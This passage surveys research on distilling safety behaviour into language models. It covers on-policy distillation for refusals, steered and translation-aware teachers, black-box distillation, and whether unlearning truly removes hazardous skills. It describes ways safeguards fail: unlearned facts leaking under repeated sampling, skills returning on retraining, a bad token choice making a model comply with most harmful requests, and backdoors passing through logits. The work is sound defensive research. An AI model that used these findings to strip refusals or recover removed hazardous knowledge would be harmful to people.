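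The teachers' training also limits the comparison. Sumit and Mansurov trained theirs on one or two thousand examples to give a single stock refusal almost every time. A commercial model's safeguards come from much broader training, overlap with its other refusals and vary in wording. The traces they leave in ordinary answers could be weaker or stronger than those of a backdoor. The students in all these experiments were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

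A more realistic experiment could use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous domain. Researchers could train a teacher to refuse all questions about beekeeping, for instance, and distil it with three sets of prompts: one with nothing about bees, one that includes neighbouring subjects such as honey and wasps, and one that includes beekeeping. They could distil with each set twice, once from the teacher's text and once from its logits, and test every student on all of these subjects. The results would show whether a student can learn a refusal condition based on meaning from prompts about neighbouring subjects, and whether it needs the logits to do so.

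## Installing refusals with a safer teacher's token probabilities

A developer who wants a student to refuse dangerous requests can include such requests in the training prompts and choose a teacher that refuses them. With access to the teacher's token probabilities, the developer can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on them. Two groups did this for safety in 2026. In their main experiments, the teacher was a copy of the student that they had modified or given extra information, so anyone with a model's weights could do the same.

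### Correcting the student's own answer

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), a technical post by an American AI company, sets out the method as a small change to reinforcement learning. For refusals, the steps would be:

1. The student receives a harmful request and writes an answer, which may comply.
2. The developer runs the teacher over that answer once. The teacher writes nothing, but its probability for each of the student's tokens is recorded.
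3. The developer subtracts the student's log-probability for each token from the teacher's. The difference is the token's reward.
4. A training update makes tokens with negative rewards less likely and tokens with positive rewards more likely.

Suppose the student starts its response with "Sure", and that it gives this token a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gives it 0.01. The token's reward is log 0.01 − log 0.6, or about −4.1. If both models give the next token a probability of 0.9, its reward is zero. Training therefore corrects the student where the two models differ.

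*TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on mathematics and planning tasks, training only on tokens where the student was confident and the teacher strongly disagreed worked nearly as well as training on every token. These were fewer than 10% of all tokens. A student that confidently begins to comply with a dangerous request is in a similar position if its safer teacher would refuse, but *TIP* did not test safety.

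This kind of correction works less well once the student has already gone wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what came before. Similarly, a teacher that would refuse at the outset may give high probabilities to the next words of a half-written harmful answer, so a safety teacher needs to keep favouring refusal well into an answer.

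### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The direction of the KL divergence affects how readily a student learns to refuse. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two possible answers, refusing and complying. The teacher refuses with probability t and the student with probability s. The two divergences are

forward: t · log(t/s) + (1 − t) · log((1 − t)/(1 − s))

reverse: s · log(s/t) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − t))

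Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Differentiating with respect to the student's logit for refusing gives the strength of the push toward refusal:

forward push: t − s

reverse push: s(1 − s) · [ log(t/(1 − t)) − log(s/(1 − s)) ]

With a teacher that refuses 95% of the time, the values are as follows.

| Student's refusal rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward push | Reverse push |
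|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.18 | 2.91 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Reverse KL is better at strengthening refusals than at creating them. As the earlier gradient formula implies, it hardly changes a student that almost never refuses. On a student that refuses half the time, however, it has a stronger effect than forward KL. Thinking Machines Lab similarly says of skills that supervised training on text can introduce new tokens, and that reverse KL then works with what the student can already produce.

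Forward and reverse KL also lead to different refusal rates when a student cannot distinguish two requests. Suppose the teacher refuses a question about nerve agents 99.9% of the time and a question about pesticides 20% of the time, and the student must use one rate for both. Forward KL is lowest at the average of the two rates, 60%. Reverse KL is lowest at the average of their log-odds, which gives a refusal rate of 94%. Reverse KL favors the teacher's more confident prediction, which is called "mode-seeking". This can make refusals firmer, but here it would also make the student refuse most questions about pesticides.

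### A teacher steered toward refusal

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher by changing a model's activations instead of training it. They found the refusal direction by comparing the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. They then added this direction at one layer, at every token position, whenever the model acted as teacher. The steered models gave almost no harmful answers, but they also refused 97–100% of harmless requests, including one for an easy way to clean a showerhead.

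Asking for safety in the system prompt was much less reliable than steering. Across seven safety benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests normally, 4.5% with a prompt telling it never to produce harmful content, and none with steering.

To avoid copying the whole teacher, the researchers trained on its probabilities for only 50 tokens in the vocabulary. To choose them, they gave the steered model harmless instructions and looked at the first five to seven tokens of each refusal. At each position, they picked out the 200 tokens whose probability steering had raised most relative to the original model, then kept the 50 tokens picked most often. When they used only the first token of each refusal, the list consisted mostly of openings such as "Sorry". Using more tokens added words like "illegal" and "harmful".

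The student then wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful requests. The loss covered every position in those answers, but at each position it compared the two models only on the 50 chosen tokens:

L = Σ_{v in the list} p_S(v) · log[ p_S(v) / p_T(v) ]

Because the sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, it is not a true KL divergence, and matching the teacher does not minimise it. If the other tokens can absorb the remaining probability, setting the derivative to zero gives log(p_S/p_T) + 1 = 0, or p_S = p_T/e. So the loss pulls each listed token's probability toward about 37% of the teacher's. This may be part of why the method is gentle. When Li and colleagues rescaled the listed probabilities to add up to 1, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell further, from 1.5% to 0.2%, but its score on school maths problems dropped from 73% to 64%.

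The table gives the main results in percent. The harmful answers are averages over the seven benchmarks with greedy decoding.

| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

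The two Qwen models improved clearly and the Llama models only slightly. The learning rate for Llama was ten times lower, which could explain much of the difference. General ability held up well under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1, Llama-3.2-3B's score on competition maths fell from 35% to 24%.

None of the students came close to the teacher, which refused everything. The Qwen models' refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled, but this was only 11 to 14 more answers out of 805. Some of these may not be refusals, because the researchers counted any answer with certain phrases as a refusal, including "illegal" and "unethical", and training had raised the probability of words like these.

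Li and colleagues say the short token list kept safety training from affecting the model's other abilities. Training on the full vocabulary did give lower average scores on maths and code, but they did not report how often a student trained that way refused harmless requests. The student also trained only on harmful requests, so it never trained on the teacher's refusals of harmless ones, such as a request to explain how to clean a showerhead. That alone might have kept it from learning to over-refuse. Almost all the test requests were also plainly harmless, and requests that only sound dangerous would be a harder test of over-refusal.

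Choosing the wrong tokens can make a model much less likely to refuse. In one variant, the researchers picked the list from answers written by the original Llama-3-8B instead of the steered version. Most of the selected tokens were line breaks. After training, the model complied with 75% of the requests in one benchmark, up from 1%. Llama's own safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so it offered little guidance at later positions.

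### The same model with an English translation

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in Swahili or Bengali. In the experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues described earlier, training on another model's multilingual answers made some students easier to misuse. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, instead used the model's own behaviour in English.

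Their teacher and student start as the same model. The student receives only a request in a language such as Bengali, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The researchers keep the teacher's weights fixed and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, so it learns to behave as if it had the translation.

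They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Their attack success rate counts both unsafe answers and unusable ones, such as gibberish. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the extra context alone lowered the average rate from 20.26% to 5.82%. After on-policy training, the student reached 5.94% without the context.

The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The attack success rates below, in percent, are averages of the published results, taken separately for these four languages and the six others.

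| Model | Teacher, all languages | Training languages, before | Training languages, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.8 | 14.0 | 3.4 | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 13.7 | 2.2 | 27.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 23.3 | 2.6 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 28.9 | 2.5 |

The improvement carried over to languages outside the training set. Qwen3's high remaining rate comes mostly from Swahili, where 61% of its answers were unusable and 7% were unsafe. In one example, the original model misread a question about selling a daughter for sex as being about a wedding. After training, the model recognised the harm in its English reasoning but then wrote nonsense in Swahili. In the other unseen languages, Qwen3's rate fell from 13.4% to 4.8%.

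The researchers also gave more weight to tokens where the teacher was confident about what came next and the student gave the teacher's preferred token a low probability. This weighting helped, but it was not the main source of the gain. Removing it raised Qwen-2.5-7B's average from 5.9% to 6.4% and Llama-3's from 2.0% to 3.3%.

The teacher's context mattered more. When the teacher was given a reference refusal instead of the English request, Llama-3's attack success rate was 11.6%, and its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48% to 19%. Qin and colleagues suggest that giving the teacher the answer encourages shortcuts. A larger teacher did not make up for missing context. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate was 12.1% when it learned on-policy from Qwen3-32B, compared with 10.0% when it learned from a copy of itself that was given the English request.

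This fits a broader finding in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the method works only if the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher offers something new. A teacher that is a copy of the student easily meets the first condition, and the translation gives it something new to offer.

Reverse KL worked better than forward KL here. On MultiJail, Qwen3's rate was 10.0% with reverse KL and 12.8% with forward KL, while Llama-3's was 2.0% with reverse and 2.7% with forward. This is roughly what the two-answer example suggests for models that can already refuse but need to do so more consistently.

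It is unclear how much this method increases over-refusal. Scores on knowledge and maths tests mostly held steady, so the students had not started refusing ordinary exam questions. But a student could pass those tests and still refuse to tell a Bengali speaker the safe dose of a medicine.

Both methods depend on the model already refusing harmful requests. A base model with no safety training would have no strong refusal behaviour to amplify, and a model that complies with such requests in English would be a poor teacher for Bengali.

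### Restoring behaviour lost in fine-tuning

The same idea could restore refusals that a model has lost during later training. The developer would keep a copy of the model from before that training and use it as the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab studied this kind of loss in an assistant for its own staff. The lab trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on internal company documents, and measured what the model knew about the documents and how well it still followed instructions. Training a model on new knowledge tends to weaken such behaviour, and the lab presents on-policy distillation as an effective way to train the behaviour on top of the knowledge. The lab did not measure refusals, but the earlier experiments on harmless fine-tuning suggest that they can be lost in a similar way.

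As a first defence, the lab mixed ordinary chat prompts into the training data, with answers written by Qwen3-8B itself. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved the model's chat abilities less well. This method needs only text, and a developer could also use it to preserve safety by including harmful requests with the original model's refusals.

The method is attractive because it can take much less computation than other training methods, as the post's figures for mathematics show. A student that scored 60% on a competition test after training on 400,000 examples reached 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation, or 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated that training on more of the teacher's text would take about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score. It also cites Alibaba's results for Qwen3, where on-policy distillation scored 74.4%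 after 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning scored 67.6% after 17,920.

### Separating the probabilities from the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, unlike in output imitation, the student gets the teacher's token probabilities and trains on its own text. Either difference could explain the safety gains.

To isolate the second, Qin and colleagues ran a version with the same teacher, requests and loss, but had the teacher write the answers. The table compares both versions with methods that train on text, again by average attack success on MultiJail in percent.

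| Model | Probabilities, student's answers | Probabilities, teacher's answers | Translated English answers | GPT-4o's safe answers | Best text-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.9 | 10.4 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.0 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 12.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 26.0 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

Training on the student's own text clearly helped Qwen-2.5 and Llama-2 but made little difference to the other two models. On a second set of harmful requests, training on the teacher's answers gave slightly better results for Qwen3 and Llama-3, so the method can work without the student's own text.

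The benefit of the probabilities is harder to judge. The closest comparison is with the translated answers, which the researchers made by translating the model's own English answers into the other languages. Training on these did worse than training with probabilities on the teacher's answers for all four models. But the text was different too, and translation could have introduced errors. To isolate the effect of the probabilities, the researchers would have had to train a student on the plain text of the same teacher's answers.

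The text-based methods may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Supervised training on GPT-4o's safe answers cut Llama-3's knowledge score from 48% to 18%, which suggests it badly damaged the model. Results also varied with the judge. On the second set of requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen3's rate was 7.6% after on-policy training and 9.1% after training on the translated answers. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the rates were nearly the same, at 4.2% and 4.6%.

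Li and colleagues likewise compared their method with training on existing preference data, not on the steered teacher's answers. A standard mixture of helpfulness and safety preferences made two of the four models considerably less safe, and Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 15.8%. But another preference method, BFPO, lowered that model's rate to 2.5%, below the 3.5% achieved with the steered teacher. BFPO used the full preference dataset, while the steered teacher needed only 100 requests. The comparison is good evidence that a developer with access to token probabilities can install refusals with little data, but it doesn't show that training on text can't achieve the same result.

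Results from outside safety training conflict on whether using the teacher's probabilities or training on the student's own text matters more. Askin and colleagues separated the two factors in their study of misaligned teachers. They found that probabilities considerably increased the transfer of an unwanted trait, while moving to the student's own text added almost nothing. In mathematics, Shao and colleagues' smaller student did about equally well after text imitation and logit distillation but scored about 10 points higher after on-policy distillation, although that method also changed the loss. Nobody seems to have run the full comparison for refusals.

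### Approximating the method from text alone

A follower can't calculate these rewards, because a commercial API doesn't usually return probabilities for text the student wrote. But the follower can still train on the student's own answers if it has another way to compare them with the teacher's.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, points out that a teacher's text mixes its decisions with its style. A small student has to learn both, even when only the decisions are useful. For refusals, the useful part is the decision to decline, and learning another model's phrasing may move the student's weights more than necessary. This is a good reason to try installing refusals with the teacher's token probabilities instead.

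Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced the missing probabilities with a second model, called a discriminator. Both the student and GPT-5-Chat answer a prompt, and the discriminator gives each answer a single score, D. Training lowers the discriminator's loss,

−log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's. The student then uses its own score as a reward for reinforcement learning, so it improves by writing answers that are harder to tell from GPT-5's. Both models keep learning together. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student found a way to exploit it after about 300 steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

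Training with the discriminator gave modest gains in chat quality. On prompts like those in training, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 48.7 to 49.2 with ordinary text imitation and to 50.8 with the discriminator. On Dolly, which was not in the training data, imitation lowered the score from 47.6 to 47.2, while the discriminator raised it to 48.5. Despite its lower scores, the student trained by imitation repeated more of GPT-5's exact phrases than the one trained with the discriminator.

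*SODA* (2026) proposes a variation, a "semi on-policy" method for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses the approach using rubrics and describes the general requirement that feedback draw on the teacher's text but apply to what the student currently writes. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of these methods transfers refusals.

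A discriminator trained only on the teacher's sampled answers could plausibly teach the student to refuse requests that the teacher nearly always refuses. If the prompts included such requests, the discriminator would probably learn that compliant answers don't look like the teacher's, and would give the student low scores for complying. But if the teacher only rarely refuses a borderline request, the sampled answers will usually contain no refusals of it, and the discriminator may even penalise the student for refusing.

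## Passing on an inability rather than a refusal

The safeguards described so far make a model unwilling to do something it can do. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus may still have the knowledge, and a clever prompt or further training can bring it out. Inability is a stronger safeguard because neither method can bring out knowledge the model never acquired. This is especially important for models with published weights, which anyone can retrain.

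### Unlearning often only hides a skill

The most dependable way to make a model incapable of something is to keep the subject out of its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on dual-use biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. But the developer has to screen the entire training set and decide what to exclude before training starts.

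Unlearning is a cheaper alternative for a model that already exists. The developer collects a small forget set, which shows the unwanted skill, and a retain set, which shows skills to keep, and trains the model on both. There are several ways to do this:

- Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
- Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) pushes the model toward giving every token the same probability on forget text.
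- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget text toward a random direction.

These methods often suppress a skill without removing it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found in *Leak@k* (2025) that unlearned models seem to have forgotten facts under greedy decoding, the usual test, but state them when sampled repeatedly. As with a rare refusal, a fact that the model states only 2% of the time has a 73% chance of appearing at least once in 64 answers. In one example, models that had unlearned a set of news articles gave the new number of a Polish bus route at least once in 64 attempts. A model retrained without the articles did too, so some of these correct answers may be guesses. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier work in which sampling recovered most of what models had supposedly forgotten.

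Retraining is a stricter test, in which researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and measure how quickly the skill returns. If the model relearns it much faster than a model that never had the skill could learn it, the knowledge was still in the weights.

### A perfect imitation of ignorance

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether the problem is only that unlearning methods poorly imitate a model that never learned the skill. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the skill to remove. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design that saw only the English. A second experiment used a 300-million-parameter model that had learned all four arithmetic operations, with multiplication and division as the skills to remove.

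They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's token probabilities on both English and Korean text, using the forward KL divergence, until the two models' outputs were almost the same. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized student to match the same oracle. Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at ten different learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery.

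| Model | Starting weights | Outputs before retraining | Return of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | No Korean | Slow |
| Fresh student | Random | Almost the same as the oracle's | About as slow as the oracle |
| Converted bilingual model | Already trained on Korean | Almost the same as the oracle's | Fast |

The arithmetic models showed the same pattern. So two models can have nearly identical logits and still differ greatly in what they can quickly relearn.

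The gradient of logit distillation, p_S(v) − p_T(v), suggests why. It shrinks to zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so training stops changing the student even if it retains knowledge the teacher lacks. For a model that has already learned Korean, the easiest way to match the oracle is presumably to keep that knowledge from affecting the output, which a little retraining can reverse. A fresh student starts without any Korean, and training it to match the oracle's probabilities doesn't teach it any.

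This kind of inability is a matter of degree. The researchers' forum post, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, reports that even the oracle for arithmetic reached about 50% on multiplication and division after the 500 steps.

### Unlearning first, then distilling into fresh weights

A developer who had an oracle would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model. Unlearning with MaxEnt raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 but hardly changed its loss on English (4.94 to 4.99). Guessing evenly among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.5. The researchers then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size, again using forward KL on the original training text. They did not need to label the Korean passages, because the teacher already gave near-uniform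 probabilities on them.

When retrained, the students recovered the unwanted skills much more slowly than their unlearned teachers did, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt had 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to retraining.

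Distilling into random weights took as many training steps as the original pre-training. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase and β scales the noise. They then distilled the unlearned model into its damaged copy until the copy regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep. This method is called UNDO. More damage made the copy more resistant but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

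A commenter on the post found this underwhelming, since getting even halfway to the resistance that filtering provides took about 30% of the computation of training from scratch. The researchers replied that developers may have faster distillation methods, and that the method adds less computation for a company that already plans to distil.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B and tested it on WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. UNDO slowed relearning, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. With α at 0.25, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, the value used in the main language and arithmetic comparisons, it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers attribute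 the weaker results to limited training, since they distilled on 300 million tokens, only 0.015% of the number Google used to pre-train the model. This is plausible, but the strong results come only from very small models.

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee suspects that no method using little compute can robustly remove a skill, because networks do not store skills in separate parts. He thinks robust removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that such damage is not sufficient. The later *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives some reason for hope. It reports that targeting the minor components of a model's internal representations reduces how much hazardous knowledge returns, but does not fully prevent recovery.

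Training on a teacher's near-uniform probabilities might have an advantage over filtering. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the unwanted subject throughout pre-training. At every model size tested, the resulting models were more than twice as resistant to later fine-tuning as models trained with filtering alone. A student of an unlearned teacher is also trained to suppress the subject whenever it comes up, whereas a model trained on filtered text never sees it.

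### A follower's student keeps what it already knows

Followers usually start from a capable pre-trained model, as DeepSeek did when it built its students on Qwen and Llama. Such a student is much like Lee's bilingual model. If Claude refuses to discuss a virus, the student may learn to refuse too, but it keeps whatever virology it learned from its own pre-training text. It would also keep that knowledge if Anthropic had removed the subject from Claude entirely. Access to Claude's logits would not remove that knowledge either, since the bilingual model quickly recovered its Korean even after closely matching the probabilities of a teacher that had never learned the language.

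Tests that use only prompts can miss this. The student in *DUET* (2026) started from a trained model and learned from the top logits of a teacher whose prompt made it withhold certain knowledge. An adversarial prompt raised the teacher's score on the forbidden questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40.0, but the student's score stayed low. The student's behavior did not depend on an instruction that another prompt could override. But Lee's results suggest that retraining would be a much harder test for a student that started from a trained model.

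### Can logits carry a hidden skill?

A student that starts from random weights can still learn more than its teacher's text shows. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small transformer on 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 112. They stopped training before it found the general rule, so it had mostly memorised the answers. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for some of these sums and tested it on the rest. With enough training sums and a temperature of 10, the student answered all the remaining sums correctly. On sums the teacher had never seen, it did only about as well as the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, where the probabilities are close to plain labels, this leakage of memorised answers disappeared.

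In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, researchers trained a small model to stop telling stories that involve trees, then distilled its logits into another small model. The student quickly relearned to write about trees, so the teacher's probabilities presumably still contained traces of the skill.

In a preliminary experiment, they also found that when the teacher kept the unwanted skill, filtering the distillation text did not stop the student from doing well on the unwanted material, probably because the remaining text was so similar. Filtering did work when the unwanted skill was Korean and the remaining text was English. They illustrate the problem with a company that has data centres in two towns, one of them secret. Even if a developer removes every sentence about the secret site, a teacher given the text "The company's data centre is in" will assign some probability to both towns.

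The commenter doubted that this would happen with a teacher unlearned by RMU. He expected such a model to produce noise on harmful text and behave almost exactly like the original elsewhere, so distilling it would be much like filtering. One of the researchers thought small differences in the logits on harmless text were important, but neither of them had tested this.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of text and logits for passing on a skill in *Beyond Owls*. They taught a Qwen teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary task that no model could have seen. The teacher then answered ordinary instructions and continued lists of words, with all digits and task-related words filtered out. A student trained on the teacher's logits for its 32 most likely tokens at each position could explain 38% of the variation in the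 network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the sampled text explained none of it, though it did learn the answer format.

Text did pass on a skill that the student already had in a weak form. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to as much as 60% after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers that had nothing to do with counting letters. A student from a different model family gained nothing. Logits passed on a backdoor more effectively than text did, as *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* also found, but text worked to some extent with 50 times as many examples.

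These students started from the same base model as their teachers, and the teachers' skills were not suppressed, so the results don't show that a student with fresh weights can recover skills suppressed by unlearning in its teacher. Lee argues in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that such a student is unlikely to recover them, partly because earlier work found that hidden traits pass only between models with the same starting weights. He speculates that distilling a deceptive model into fresh weights might even produce a genuinely aligned one.

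That part of the argument now looks weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that preferences for animals can pass between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, through both number sequences and on-policy logits. With on-policy logits, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these were simple preferences, and the students had already been pre-trained. Students taken from very early in pre-training acquired almost nothing. This gives a fresh student only limited protection, because it keeps learning from the teacher after that early stage.

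In one test, a 160-million-parameter model taught a 410-million-parameter one, and almost none of the animal preference transferred once the researchers left animal names out of the loss. When the teacher and student started from the same model, leaving out the names sharply reduced the transfer but did not stop it. If suppressed knowledge behaves similarly, most of the transfer would come from the probabilities of the forbidden words, which thorough unlearning should lower. Distilling from logits is therefore most likely to pass on a suppressed skill when the unlearning is shallow and the distillation text is close to the forbidden subject. The risk is probably higher if the student and teacher share a base model. Keeping only 256 sampled tokens per position, as Google did for Gemma 3, might reduce it slightly, because the sample would usually miss a forbidden word with a probability of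 0.1%.

Nobody seems to have distilled the same unlearned teacher into one fresh student from text and another from logits, then compared how quickly they relearn the hidden skill. Text would probably pass on less of that skill, but it would also be a slow way to train a model from random weights.

### What this implies for small models made in-house

A developer that distils its own models could first apply unlearning to the teacher's dangerous skills, then start the student from random weights. Safety training alone is not a substitute. According to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, companies typically distil before post-training, when the teacher has not yet learned to refuse. Even a teacher that refuses questions about viruses would presumably still predict the next word of a virology textbook well, and a student trained to match those predictions would learn virology.

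If a student is distilled during post-training, as Gemma 3 and the small Qwen3 models were, it already has its knowledge from pre-training. Distillation can then train it to refuse but can't remove that knowledge. Pruned models such as Llama 3.2 start with some of the teacher's weights, so they might keep a skill that was only suppressed in the teacher.

A small model may still be less dangerous than its teacher because it can hold less knowledge or because its developer filtered the pre-training text, as Google did for Gemma. The experiments with similar training text somewhat support the earlier worry that a more knowledgeable teacher could undo part of that filtering.

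The main experiments by Lee and colleagues used students of the same size as their teachers and broad, easily separated skills. No one has tested whether a much smaller student of a large commercial model would inherit an inability in the same way, or whether a teacher that only refuses could pass on any inability.
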